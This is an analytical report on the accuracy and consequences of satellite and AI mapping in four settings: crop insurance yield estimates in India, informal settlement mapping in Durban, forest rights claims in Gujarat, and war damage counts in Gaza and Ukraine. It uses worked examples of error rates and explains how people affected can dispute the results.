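The guidelines require a weight of at least 30% for the satellite estimate in the first year, with gradual increases later. States that record too few of their sample plots through an approved phone app must give it more, up to 50%. Mahaur and Khurana report weights of 30% in five states, 40% in Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh, and 100% in Madhya Pradesh. HSAC's *GeoSpatial Technology for Crop yield Estimation (YES-TECH)* (2026) gives 30% for Haryana. The manual's main argument for 30% is that a smaller weight would have no meaningful effect on the result, but this doesn't show that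 the models are accurate enough to justify that weight.

### A difference of 250 kilograms

Suppose farmers in the guidelines' wheat example are insured for 40,000 rupees per hectare. The sample plots average 2,850 kilograms per hectare, and the satellite model estimates 3,100.

| Weight of the satellite estimate | Yield used (kg per hectare) | Payment per hectare (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,850 | 2,101 |
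| 30% | 2,925 | 1,104 |
| 40% | 2,950 | 771 |
| 50% | 2,975 | 439 |
| 100% | 3,100 | 0 |

The two estimates differ by less than 9%, but giving the satellite estimate a weight of 30% cuts the farmers' payment almost in half, and a weight above about 63% reduces it to zero.

The permitted error is much larger than this difference. The manual's section on crop simulation says that a model's typical error on past harvests should not exceed 30%, and that villages above that limit should not use the method. The measure is the normalised root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. On a harvest of 2,850 kilograms, 30% is 855 kilograms. Insurers' own remote sensing staff told Mahaur and Khurana there was room for an error of 20–30%. HSAC reports accuracy between 75% and 95% in Haryana.

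Sample plots are imprecise too. If individual fields typically differ from the village average by 30%, the average of four random plots will typically be off by 15%, or more than 400 kilograms here. Neither method could then reliably show whether this village's harvest was above or below the threshold. Combining the two should reduce the random errors, which can help or hurt the farmers.

A consistent bias is more harmful because it affects payments every year. The manual requires technicians to run each model on past seasons back to 2017, but says the results are not meant to change the thresholds. Satellite yields are therefore compared with thresholds from sample plots. A model that always estimates yields 8% higher than the plots will reduce payments, even if it ranks good and bad years perfectly. Comparing its estimates with a threshold from the same model would largely cancel that bias.

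### Why a correct average can leave a farmer unpaid

If the village has 20 wheat farms of equal size, and 19 harvest 3,200 kilograms per hectare while pests destroy the whole crop on the last one, the village average is 3,040 kilograms per hectare. That is just above the threshold of 3,008, so the farmer who lost everything gets no payment for the shortfall, even if the average is measured perfectly.

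The scheme has separate procedures for local disasters such as hail and for losses after the harvest. An optional add-on covers damage by wild animals. One farmer in the Sehore district of Madhya Pradesh asked Mahaur and Khurana what a satellite could do about the herd of deer that had just ruined the village's crops. Without the add-on, the farmer might not have been compensated even if an official had visited.

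District officials also described two farmers with adjacent fields of the same size who received 40,000 and 60,000 rupees. The yield formula gives the same payout rate to everyone who grows the same crop in the same insurance unit, though farmers' leaders have cited such cases as evidence against the satellite estimates. The fields may have been in different units, the farmers may have insured different crops or areas, or one may have had a separate claim for local damage. A satellite error could explain the gap only if the fields were in different units or had different crops.

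### Payments of a few rupees

In late 2025, India's agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, ordered an inquiry after farmers complained of insurance payments of only a few rupees. It is not known whether satellite estimates caused those payments.

The formula can produce tiny payments however the yield is measured. In the wheat example, a payment of five rupees for one hectare would mean that the yield was less than 400 grams below the threshold. A very small insured plot, or payment in instalments, could also explain such a small sum. To find the cause, investigators would need each village's threshold, sample results and satellite estimate, and the weight given to that estimate.

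The guidelines let each state set a minimum value for claims. Money from claims below it goes to a national technology fund, which helps to pay for YES-TECH, instead of to the farmer. Very small transfers may not be worth processing, but adding the money to the farmer's next payment would be fairer.

### Soybean farmers and empty pods

Madhya Pradesh began using satellite-based yield estimates to settle crop insurance claims in 2022, a year before the national programme did. It is the only major farming state to give them full weight. India's forest rights rules, by contrast, allow satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence.

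Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in three districts where some had demanded a return to crop cutting. Large soybean growers said their payments had fallen sharply. One farmer in Sehore reported losing more than 60% of the soybean crop in at least two of the past four years and receiving nothing. Many wheat and rice growers were satisfied, mainly because the money now came sooner.

The growers' strongest technical complaint is about soybeans that look healthy but have empty pods. A local agriculture officer confirmed several such cases near Bhopal. Threshing and weighing a sample reveals the missing beans, but satellite images show a full green canopy. State officials replied that the cause was probably poor farm management or the seed variety. The cause might affect whether insurance should cover the loss, but a model that cannot distinguish empty pods from full ones overestimates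 the harvest in either case. Nobody has published a comparison showing how often this happened or how many insurance payments it prevented.

Mahaur and Khurana's *Beyond the lens* describes another farmer in Sehore, Makhan Singh Mewada, who lost his 2025 monsoon crop to unseasonal rain and animals. His case shows how hard it is to isolate the satellite's effect. The rain should have lowered the yield estimate if it damaged enough of the village's fields, but the basic cover may have excluded the animal damage.

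Madhya Pradesh still paid crop insurance to many farmers for that season. On 19 July 2026 its chief minister released 14.6 billion rupees to 1.05 million farmers, according to IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). The average payment was about 13,900 rupees. The money came roughly nine months after the autumn harvest, which weakens the claim that satellite estimates make payments prompt.

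### The case against the sample plots

Insurers and officials blame the lower payments on years of manipulated crop cutting. They told Mahaur and Khurana that large landowners had used their influence over local officials to have yields recorded as lower than they were. District officials said that some claims had been paid where there was no loss. Small farmers also complained that well-connected neighbours had received large payments, so the accusation doesn't come only from people who would gain from smaller claims.

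False low yields raise payments at first but later reduce them, because they lower the threshold below which the insurance pays. Mahaur and Khurana give an example with a soybean harvest of 750 kilograms per hectare and a sum insured of 42,000 rupees. If past yields were reported honestly and the threshold is 999 kilograms, the farmer receives 10,468 rupees. If past yields were under-reported and the threshold is 762.3 kilograms, the farmer receives about 677 rupees for the same harvest, and honest farmers in the village lose as much per hectare as those who cheated.

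Mahaur and Khurana conclude that this is the main reason for the drop in payments. But their evidence is mostly interviews, and the drop may have other causes. State officials say that crop losses have been smaller since 2022, which farmers dispute. The period of lower payments in the report also begins in 2021, before the satellite estimates.

The explanation also conflicts with state officials' statement that the AI models were trained on the old crop-cutting records. If those records understated yields, the models should also predict low yields, which would raise payments and offset at least part of the effect of the low thresholds. The officials expect accuracy to improve as the models train on yields produced by the technology itself. But if a model fails to detect empty pods, its own estimates will repeat that error, and correcting it will require new, honestly weighed samples.

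Satellites can also help protect the samples from manipulation. In smart sampling, software uses a crop map and a rough map of plant health to choose plots that represent the village. Officials learn the locations only shortly before the harvest, and they must photograph each cut and record its time and position. People still weigh the crop, so the empty pods would lower the measured yield. This addresses much of the insurers' complaint without relying on a satellite to estimate the final yield, although four plots would remain a small sample.

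### Who can dispute an estimate

The detailed procedure for yield disputes covers states and insurers. An insurer that doubts the field data must object within seven days, or it is treated as having accepted them. The state's agriculture department then has seven days to resolve the matter, after which either side can appeal to a state technical committee.

The insurer can appeal further to the central committee only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 25%, among other conditions. It must also have evidence that officials broke the sampling rules in at least 20% of the district's insurance units or planned samples for that crop, and support its objection with satellite, weather or model data. The 250-kilogram difference in the wheat example would be far too small, so the state department's decision would be final.

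The guidelines do not let one kind of measurement win every time:

- If the state delivers its field data late, the insurer can settle claims on technology-based yields alone.
- If the central committee sends a dispute to technical experts, they look for villages where the field result differs sharply from satellite and weather indicators. They then combine the field result with a model estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error.
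- If a joint survey cannot agree on how much of a village's land went unsown because of bad weather, satellite and weather data count for 70% and the survey for 30%. The result is binding on everyone, including the farmers.

Insurers have much better access to the evidence than farmers. They can watch the crop cutting and see its photographs and data. In Madhya Pradesh they also run their own yield models, and the state's technicians sometimes take the results into account after discussions. This can catch mistakes, but insurers save money whenever the official yield goes up, and farmers have no comparable chance to submit their own estimates.

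Farmers can complain to grievance committees at district and state level. But district officials told Mahaur and Khurana that they often did not know how a yield had been calculated, and farmers said they did not know whom to ask for the data. Agriculture departments and insurers have varying access to the estimates through the national insurance portal. A farmer's own sales receipts would prove little, because the payment depends on the village average. To challenge the estimate, villagers would have to pool harvest records from many farms and obtain the official figures for comparison.

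## Informal settlements in Durban and forest land claims in India

Insured farmers and borrowers have papers they can use to dispute a satellite map. People who live in shacks on unsurveyed land, or who farm inside a state forest, often have no registered title, and an aerial map may be the first official record of their home or field. The map can help them get a water pipe or a land title, but it also shows officials where people are living without permission.

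Durban is part of eThekwini, a municipality on South Africa's east coast. eThekwini Municipality's *Smart City tools for People-Centred Development* (2025) lists 605 informal settlements with nearly 333,000 households, just over a quarter of the city's population. At the usual pace of public housing construction, clearing the backlog would take more than 80 years. According to *Upgrading informal settlements using Artificial Intelligence for better city planning*, by the UN's technology unit for cities, UNITAC, the city used to track the settlements with 15 land monitors on the ground, about one for every 39 settlements, and with staff who marked structures by hand on aerial photographs.

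### How BEAM maps a shack

In 2021 eThekwini answered a UNITAC call for proposals, and UNITAC built the Building and Establishment Automated Mapper (BEAM) for the municipality. People first label rooftops in sample photographs. A deep-learning model trained on those labels identifies the pixels in new photographs that it classifies as roof, and these areas are converted into building outlines. BEAM's maps are therefore machine-classified, though local experts helped to distinguish formal from informal areas and to identify objects the model should ignore, such as buses and tents.

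For *Responsible AI for Cities* (2025), Tonnarelli and Mora interviewed 13 managers and technical staff at the city and UNITAC in 2023, while the city was still testing BEAM. They report that BEAM was 94% accurate on photographs from 2019. If this is the share of pixels labelled correctly, it is a poor measure of how many roofs BEAM finds, because most pixels in the city show no roof.

BEAM did significantly worse on the 2020 photographs, and UNITAC had to retrain it. The weather, the season and the time of the flight had changed, and the camera can change too. The city had hoped to run BEAM on its archive, which goes back to the 1990s, but someone would have had to label samples and retrain the model for each set of photographs.

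This makes it risky to measure growth by comparing two years. Suppose a settlement grows from 1,000 shacks to 1,050, and BEAM finds 94% of them in the first year but 85% in the second. The count would fall from 940 to about 890, even though the settlement grew.

When the city's central mapping office took over the project, it wanted outlines of every building in eThekwini. UNITAC had trained the model on shacks, and the model performed poorly on larger buildings in formal neighbourhoods and industrial areas.

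UNITAC advertises a processing time of 72 hours for the whole city. At 80 seconds for each of about 3,000 image tiles, the computing alone takes 67 hours. City staff estimate that the whole process takes three or four weeks because of office hours, slow networks and power cuts. The city also had to buy a computer powerful enough to run BEAM. BEAM is still much faster than extracting the outlines largely by hand from laser scans, which one official estimated could take a year and a half. The handmade outlines are more precise, so BEAM is an improvement for a rough city-wide picture but may be worse for mapping a single dwelling.

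BEAM mapped 1,530,546 building footprints in eThekwini. ITU's *Leveraging technology for sustainable urban development* (2026), a set of slides, describes this as far more than the most recent census captured. But UNITAC's *Mapping informal settlements with AI* warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The 2022 census counted 1,122,738 households, while BEAM counts buildings of every kind, including shops and factories. One household may use several buildings, and a block of flats may contain a hundred households, so the difference of about 408,000 is not a count of homes that the census missed.

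### Why crowded roofs merge

Many of eThekwini's settlements have more than 200 dwellings per hectare, which leaves less than 50 square metres for each dwelling and its share of the paths. Where iron sheets from two shacks touch or overlap, they appear in aerial images as one continuous surface. A gap between roofs also disappears if it is narrower than a pixel or two, or in deep shadow. A single roof patched with sheets of different colours, however, can look like several roofs.

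The usual test for building maps heavily penalises small errors where shacks stand close together. Testers divide the area that the mapped and true outlines share by the total area the two cover together, a ratio called intersection over union, and usually count a building as found if the ratio is at least 0.5. Suppose a 3-square-metre gap separates two 30-square-metre shacks, and the model draws one outline around both. The ratio for each shack is 30/63, or 0.48, so the test records two missed buildings and one false one, although the total roof area is only 5% too high.

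Misalignment also lowers the score more for small buildings. If an outline is 2 metres out of place, a shack measuring 5 by 5 metres scores 0.43 and counts as missed, while a warehouse measuring 20 by 20 metres scores 0.82.

Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, a study led by the World Bank, tested seven datasets in 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. Three of the datasets outline individual buildings:

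| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Error in total building area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 72% | 93% | +9% |
| Global Building Atlas | 53% | 72% | +12% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 46% | 45% | −5% |

These are medians across the places tested. 3D-GloBFP came closest to the true building area even though it found fewer than half of the buildings, because the buildings it missed and the false ones it added roughly cancel out. A planner estimating a district's population might prefer it, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular house exists. Overture's lead may be partly artificial, because Overture draws on OpenStreetMap, which was also a source for some of the reference data.

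Four other datasets, which mark grid cells as built-up instead of outlining buildings, did better in dense areas. In the coarser test, a one-hectare cell counted as built-up if it contained just 20 square metres of building, so the test is easy to pass in a crowded settlement. WSF Tracker scored best on this test but overestimated the building area almost threefold.

Balogun and colleagues left out every building smaller than 20 square metres to avoid drawing errors in the data. This would have excluded a shack measuring 4 by 4.5 metres, so the results probably overstate how well the datasets perform in the poorest settlements. They conclude that small or closely spaced structures are hard to extract reliably, and that their results do not show that any of the datasets is fit for decisions about individual buildings.

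*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared building outlines from Google and Microsoft with those in OpenStreetMap. Where Microsoft's outlines overlapped OpenStreetMap's, the average overlap ratio was 0.84 in Houston, 0.56 in Accra, 0.52 in Nairobi and 0.46 in Caracas. Google's ratio in Caracas was 0.27. The comparison covers whole cities, so it does not isolate informal areas. OpenStreetMap is also patchy, with only 12,395 buildings in Caracas against Google's 387,049, so the many Google buildings there without a match may well be real.

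Gaps in these datasets can affect disaster aid, because a damage model that relies on existing building outlines cannot grade damage to a shack that has no outline. *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, which examined four global datasets, notes that aid agencies may use them to estimate damage where local data are lacking.

### What residents can see and correct

Most of the people Tonnarelli and Mora interviewed saw no need to involve residents in BEAM. One city manager said the tool only did an existing job more cheaply and quickly. A technical officer disagreed, saying that communities should know about the margin of error if the city bases decisions on the map, and that they could help find the gaps.

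UNITAC held an advisory meeting with outside groups. Its *Leveraging local expertise to enhance urban sustainability with BEAM* thanks twelve participants by name. Seven worked for the city, and two came from Slum Dwellers International and the Community Organisation Resource Centre, which work with shack dwellers. Such a meeting can influence the tool's design, but it does not let residents correct the tool's outline of a house.

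Residents can look up their settlement in eThekwini Municipality's *eThekwini Informal Settlements* (2025), a public list that gives each settlement's estimated number of households and a preliminary category indicating the city's plans for it. The list gives 40 households for 132 Wandbeck Road and 216 for 1726 Road in Umlazi, which has three question marks instead of a category. People who know these settlements could dispute either number, but the list does not show individual dwellings, and there is no sign of a procedure for residents to challenge what BEAM has drawn.

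City officials accept some error because they use the map for a first estimate. One told Tonnarelli and Mora that an error of 1% either way on about 315,000 structures would be acceptable, since staff investigate in more detail once they select a settlement for a project. This is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly. But 1% is 3,150 structures, as many as in almost 79 settlements the size of the one on Wandbeck Road. If the errors are concentrated in a few dense settlements, the city may rank those too low to select them, and staff would then never do the detailed count that would reveal the mistake.

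Residents' organisations already use another method, enumeration, in which people from the settlement help count and map it house by house. One city manager who worked on BEAM considered this a better way to involve communities than discussing the software with them. Enumeration can establish how many families share a roof, which aerial photographs don't show. But it is much slower, and it produces a list of residents, which is more sensitive than a map of roofs.

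The two methods would work well together. Enumerators could start from BEAM's outlines, split the merged roofs and add the missing ones. Their corrections could then serve as training labels for the next year's photographs. Tonnarelli and Mora recommend community feedback and checks on the ground, and cite a project in Accra that combined satellite analysis with field observations and interviews at local institutions.

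eThekwini has some experience with this kind of exchange. Its flood warning system combines rain and river gauges with residents' observations, partly through WhatsApp groups. A phone-based system for reporting broken services was less open. The city itself concluded that communities were not empowered to log faults.

### Services and evictions

The main argument for mapping settlements is financial. UNITAC explains that South Africa allocates urban development funds according to a census held only every ten years, so a fast-growing settlement can go without funding for a long time. Newer counts help the city request national money for free basic services. The city plans to upgrade 60% of its settlements, with more than 260,000 households, in place and in stages. UNITAC reports that BEAM has helped eThekwini see where settlements are growing, but it gives no example of a settlement that got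 water or electricity as a result.

The city has earmarked fewer than 14% of the households for relocation, at most about 46,000, mainly because their sites are unsafe. Private landowners could evict others, since they own 30% of the land. The shack dwellers' movement Abahlali baseMjondolo condemned a sharp rise in forced evictions across South Africa in late 2024, according to allAfrica's *Abahlali Basemjondolo Condemns Forced Evictions in South Africa*. That rise explains why residents might not welcome an AI map, although it has no known connection with AI mapping.

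UNITAC's staff saw this danger. They told Tonnarelli and Mora that UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for human settlements, has an agreement with eThekwini that limits the data to planning and rules out their use for eviction. South Africa's 1998 law against illegal evictions also requires a court order to remove people from their homes. The law is the stronger protection because it applies to private landowners too. BEAM is open source, and the aerial photographs it used in Cape Town are public, so a landowner there with enough technical skill could make a similar map without the UN's data.

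Cape Town's project also matters for people outside the settlements. In 2025 BEAM added 822,390 footprints to the city's records, most of them backyard dwellings that homeowners often rent out, according to UNITAC. The city checked some of them on the ground. UNITAC (2026) reports that the enhanced version used there can separate formal from informal structures. This label helps planners who want to provide toilets and taps for backyard tenants, but it also turns a map of roofs into something close to a list of buildings that may lack approval.

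BEAM's maps have not led to an eviction or a demolition notice in any documented case. The closest example comes from forest villages in the Indian state of Gujarat, where removal notices were based on aerial or satellite images, probably interpreted by people rather than AI.

### How Gujarat rejected forest claims

India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 lets people claim title to forest land they occupied before 13 December 2005. The village assembly, or gram sabha, examines each claim and sends a recommendation to official committees at sub-divisional and district level. Claimants must provide at least two of the kinds of evidence listed in the rules. Besides documents, the list includes physical traces on the land and the testimony of elders, which matters because many families never had any paperwork.

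Gujarat checked claims against maps that the state's remote sensing institute, BISAG, had made from satellite images. Accounts of the dispute do not mention a trained model, so BISAG's staff probably interpreted the images by eye. By early 2013 officials had checked 154,657 claims and found 55,025 (about 36%) valid, according to Counterview (2013). ARCH Vahini, a voluntary organisation that works with tribal communities in the state, complained that many of the rejected claims had the two required pieces of evidence and the support of the village assembly.

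The national government had already objected to this practice in July 2012, when the Ministry of Tribal Affairs (2012) wrote to the states that some officials were using satellite imagery as the only evidence on a claim. It instructed the states to use such technology to supplement the claimant's evidence, not to replace it. The rules, which the government amended that year, contain the same principle. The ministry explains in its answers to common questions that a committee must give detailed reasons when it rejects a claim that the village has approved, and may not reject one merely on technical or procedural grounds.

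In 2011, ARCH petitioned the Gujarat High Court to declare the state's use of satellite images "highly unscientific, defective, unsatisfactory and illegal" and to cancel the rejections based on them. In May 2013, the court ordered the state to review all the rejected claims and to consider every kind of evidence that the Act accepts, not just BISAG's maps, according to Down To Earth's *Can technology support forest rights process*.

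### Why an old image can miss a field

A family's plot may be only a fifth of a hectare, about 45 metres on each side. In an image with 30-metre pixels, at most one pixel would lie entirely inside such a plot. The other pixels that overlap the plot would mix the crop with the surrounding forest.

Trees make the problem worse, because many forest communities leave useful ones standing among their crops, and the canopy hides the crops, as it does shaded coffee. Down To Earth describes a study of claims in Maharashtra that assumed cultivated land would have no tree cover, which critics took as a sign that its makers did not understand tribal farming. An image taken after the harvest, or in a year when the family left the land fallow, may also show nothing that looks like a field.

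A hypothetical example shows what follows for the evidence. Suppose 80 out of 100 claims are genuine, the old image shows a field on 60% of the genuine plots, and 5% of the false claims also look like fields:

| | Field visible | No field visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine claim | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| False claim | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

A claim is almost certainly genuine if a field is visible. Of the claims with no visible field, 32 are genuine and 19 are false, so an official who rejected them all would wrongly turn away 32 families. The law's caution about imagery therefore makes statistical sense, because the absence of a visible field is only weak evidence against a claim.

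The calculation changes if most claims are false, as some officials in the state of Telangana feared. Telangana called for new applications in November 2021. Government sources told the *Deccan Chronicle* that satellite images would have shown that most or all of the claimed land was occupied after the 2005 cut-off (*Satellite imagery that speaks the truth, falls by wayside*). The state's tribal welfare department used the ministry's 2012 letter to argue against checking the images. If only 30 of 100 claims were genuine, a claim with no visible field would have about a 15% chance of being genuine. Images would then be very useful for choosing which plots to inspect, but rejecting all such claims without an inspection would still deprive 12 families of land they were entitled to.

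False claims may be rarer than such officials think. A private company carried out the Maharashtra study for the state's forest department and classed only 2% of the claims it investigated as false, according to critics quoted in The Hindu's *Campaigners rubbish satellite-based study of FRA implementation* (2013). The critics thought even this figure was based on a misreading of the law.

### Ten days to leave the land

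The High Court's order did not end the practice. The Federal reports that Gujarat did not carry out the review. According to Down To Earth's *Spirit of forest law being quashed in Gujarat*, ARCH went back to court over the rejection of 113,000 of 182,000 claims in 13 districts. Counterview's *Gujarat govt admits slow progress in land allocation to tribal farmers* (2017) describes 142 identically worded rejection letters that referred to satellite imagery and a lack of proof. Identical letters are hard to reconcile with a duty to give each claimant detailed reasons.

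In February 2019, India's Supreme Court directed 21 states to evict people whose claims had failed. It suspended the order on 28 February. While the order stood, a family whose field could not be seen on an old image could have lost its home as well as its claim.

Sabarkantha's district committee met in December 2023 and rejected about 30 claims from the village of Khedasan for a second time. Land Conflict Watch's *Villagers in Gujarat allege wrongful rejection of FRA claims* reports that the villagers had elders' testimony and that a site inspection by the village assembly had confirmed they occupied the land. The villagers say the committee didn't call them to the meeting or give them time to produce more evidence.

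In March 2024 a forest officer accused the villagers of making false claims, citing satellite images. He gave them ten days from receipt of the notice to remove their "unauthorised possession" and told them of a complaint against them under the state's land-grabbing law, according to Newslaundry's *Why Gujarat’s use of tech to verify forest rights claims is concerning* (2024). Newslaundry also reports a High Court case against an earlier notice.

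The committee could at most conclude that the villagers had not proved they occupied the land before the cut-off, which does not make their claims false. The forest officer treated the same images as proof of dishonesty. The villagers had given the state the locations of their plots when they asked it to recognise their occupation, so making a claim exposed them to removal. Ten days is very little time to find a lawyer, and an archived image from 2005 is even harder to find.

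### Villagers' maps and AI alerts

Satellite images can also help claimants. In Gujarat's Narmada district, residents mapped their own plots by walking them with GPS devices, with help from ARCH Vahini. In this kind of mapping, people lay the outlines over satellite images and show them to the village assembly, where neighbours can object to a boundary. The Centre for Science and Environment describes the checking of claims in the district's Shoolpaneshwar wildlife sanctuary as transparent and objective.

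Claims of this kind will continue for years. In March 2026 the Gujarat High Court (2026) ruled on the case of people whom officials had refused claim forms because the deadline had supposedly passed. The court relied on a 2022 letter in which the ministry said that the Act sets no such deadline, and directed the state to provide the forms. These claimants have to prove where their families were farming more than 20 years ago. As the elders who remember die, officials will be more tempted to rely on the old images, even though these are no clearer than before.

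Newer systems detect recent changes. Neighbouring Madhya Pradesh has introduced AI alerts in five forest divisions as a pilot, according to ThePrint. Software compares satellite images from different dates and classifies changes in land use, so these maps are machine-made, unlike BISAG's. Indian Masterminds' *Madhya Pradesh becomes first state to launch real time forest alert system* reports that the system can detect changes as small as 10 by 10 metres. When someone sows a crop or builds in the forest, an alert goes to the divisional forest officer, who sends a guard to investigate.

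Using the alert as a lead in this way is compatible with the rule on forest claims. The problem arises if the guard or a committee treats the alert as evidence that the farmer has no right to be there. A field that a family has worked since 1990 and left fallow for three years will look like a new clearing when they sow it again. Neither the new crop nor the alert is evidence of whether the family occupied the land in 2005.

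The forest department could avoid many wrongful visits by checking each alert against recognised titles and pending claims before sending guards. It should also ask guards to record whether the farmer has filed a claim, because their reports feed back into the system. If guards record old fields as new encroachments, the software may learn to flag more old fields.

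## Counting destroyed buildings in Gaza and Ukraine

Independent inspectors often cannot reach Gaza or the front line in Ukraine to check a map, as officials in Durban or Gujarat can, so most counts of destroyed buildings there come from satellite images. Analysts at the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) count by eye, using high-resolution optical images. University researchers have automated the work using free radar images, and journalists have relied heavily on the results. Scientific American found that more than 120 news articles had cited one radar project, which estimated that Israel may have damaged or destroyed over half of the buildings in northern Gaza by mid-November 2023.

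### How radar reveals damage

The radar images come from Sentinel-1, a European satellite whose pulses have a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres. A standing building returns much the same echo on every pass, but the echo changes when the building collapses.

Researchers measure this change in two ways. The simpler one compares the strength of the echo and keeps the 10-metre pixels. The other uses radar coherence, which measures how similar two radar images of a place are on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence also uses the echo's phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns, so it can reveal shifts of a few centimetres. But calculating it blurs the image to 40-metre pixels.

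Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, used coherence to map damage about once a week during the first year of the war:

1. They pair each wartime image with about two dozen pre-war images and average the coherence of the pairs for every pixel.
2. They repeat this with an image from the same season a year earlier in place of the wartime one. This gives the pixel's normal coherence and how much it varies.
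3. They flag the pixel if its coherence has dropped by more than a fixed amount and is also more than two standard deviations below normal.
4. They leave out places where the signal was too unstable before the war for this test to work.
5. They lay the flagged pixels over 330,079 building outlines drawn by volunteers, and count a building as damaged if flagged pixels cover at least 99% of its outline.

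Suppose the fixed amount is 0.2, and a city block has a normal coherence of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If its coherence falls to 0.45, the drop of 0.25 is about three standard deviations, and the method flags it. In an orchard with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same drop could be ordinary plant growth, so the method leaves the orchard out and misses any house destroyed there. About 14% of Gaza's buildings stood in places the method left out.

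The 99% rule may not exclude every intact building. One pixel covers 1,600 square metres, while the average building outline covers 160, so several buildings can share a pixel. If a bomb flattens two of them, the method may also count a third that is still intact, because its whole outline lies inside the flagged pixel.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Scher and Van Den Hoek state in their study's summary that the method detected 92.5% of UNOSAT's damage labels, but the detection rate in their results is lower. Where the radar signal was stable enough, the method found 86.2% of the places that UNOSAT's analysts had marked as damaged. The 92.5% is the average of that figure and the 98.8% of pre-war checks in which the method correctly reported no damage. Across all of UNOSAT's damage locations, including those where the signal was not stable enough, the method found 74.8%.

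The false-alarm rate of 1.2% also comes from the pre-war check, in which the researchers ran the method on pre-war images of the same locations and counted how often it reported damage. This is a good way to find errors caused by rain, crops or construction, and some of the false alarms were unfinished buildings that had since gained roofs and solar panels. But the check provides little evidence of how often the method flags an intact house next to a ruin, because there were few fresh ruins before the war.

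Ballinger's *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) does test for that error. His pixel-wise t-test uses the strength of the echo. It compares about 30 images from the year before the war with about five from the two months after the date of interest:

t = (mean after − mean before) ÷ √(variance before ÷ number before + variance after ÷ number after)

A large t means the echo has changed by much more than its usual variation. The program calculates t for two flight directions and two orientations of the radar wave, then keeps the largest of the four values, ignoring their signs. Using four tests instead of one makes false alarms more likely. If each test had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an unchanged pixel and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 4%. A significant result also shows only that something changed, and the change could be a new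 roof rather than damage.

The program averages the values inside each building outline and applies a threshold. Ballinger compared the results with UNOSAT's labels for 633,199 buildings in 12 places, including these five:

| Place | Share of buildings damaged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, Syria | 45% | 64% | 91% |
| Gaza | 34% | 53% | 82% |
| Mosul, Iraq | 12% | 39% | 46% |
| Chernihiv, Ukraine | 3% | 46% | 55% |
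| Kharkiv, Ukraine | 0.9% | 25% | 32% |

Large buildings count for more in the scores. In Gaza, almost half of the building area the program flagged belonged to buildings UNOSAT had not marked as damaged. Ballinger used UNOSAT's labels to choose the threshold for each city, so the program would probably do worse in a new war where nobody had labelled damage yet.

Most of the false positives were close to real damage, with a median distance of 31 metres to the nearest damaged building. Ballinger suggests that some of these buildings had damaged walls that UNOSAT's analysts could not see from above. This is plausible because radar images buildings from the side. A simpler explanation, also plausible, is that a 10-metre pixel often covers parts of two buildings. A relief planner can ignore a 31-metre error, but a homeowner may find the wrong house marked as damaged. Ballinger writes that high-stakes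 decisions about reconstruction must always have a "human in the loop".

### Rare damage in Syria and Ukraine

When a war covers a whole country, most buildings are intact, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as in the hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings. Mueller, Hersh and colleagues addressed this problem in Syria using sharp optical images in *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (2020; published in a journal in 2021).

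Researchers divided Aleppo into more than 95,000 small squares and trained a neural network to compare a 2011 image of each square with later ones. UNOSAT had labelled destruction in the city on only four dates. Because little was rebuilt during the fighting, the researchers assumed that destroyed buildings stayed destroyed, which let them apply the labels to images from other dates.

In September 2016, only 2.8% of the squares contained a destroyed building. The network's average precision was 82% on a test sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact squares, but 11% with the city's real proportions. A second program, which also used data from neighbouring squares and other dates, raised this to 33%. In Daraa, where about 1% of the squares were destroyed, average precision was 12% even with the second program. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people need to check the results in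 cities with little destruction.

Rare damage is also a problem for the national count in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024). The program is a Random Forest, the same kind of model that MapBiomas uses to outline clearings. It compares the strength of radar echoes in 2020 with their strength in successive three-month periods. The researchers trained it on UNOSAT labels from four areas, including Mariupol, and tested it on 14 others. On the same test, it found 84.6% of the damage, while Ballinger's method found 76.3%.

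At the threshold that gave this result, the program's precision was 67.1%. For the national map, the researchers chose a stricter threshold, which raised precision to 90.3% but lowered recall to 46.5%. At that recall, a ruined house would have had a slightly less than even chance of appearing on the map.

The national total is also less certain than a precision of 90% suggests. Dietrich and colleagues estimate that the war damaged more than 400,000 buildings in its first two years, about 2.7% of the 15 million they checked. In their test, the program wrongly flagged 2.7% of undamaged places at the stricter threshold. If that rate applied to all 15 million buildings, the program would wrongly flag about 400,000.

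The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because the national count averages the scores across each building and excludes buildings that the program had already flagged before the invasion. The flagged buildings also cluster along the front line, as real damage would. But a building is counted if it exceeds the threshold in any one of eight periods, which makes false alarms more likely. The published test doesn't show how much of the total is real damage. Dietrich and colleagues write that their method "cannot confirm damage to an individual building" and recommend it for deciding where to gather better evidence.

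A threshold that works in one city may fail in another. *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses coherence to calculate a probability of destruction for each building every 12 days. In a test on the 2020 port explosion in Beirut, the method found 95.5% of the destroyed buildings. With the same threshold, it found only 43% in central Mariupol. The Beirut test covered about 22 buildings at the harbour, many of them large and easy to detect.

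### UNOSAT's counts for Gaza

UNOSAT's analysts give every damaged structure they can see one of four grades. "Destroyed" means that at least half of the structure has collapsed, and the next two grades are severe and moderate damage. The lowest grade, "possible damage", can mean that there is a little debris nearby, that the analyst is unsure, or that damaged buildings surround the structure. UNOSAT's total rose by 39% in a month, partly because it began publishing this grade in April 2024.

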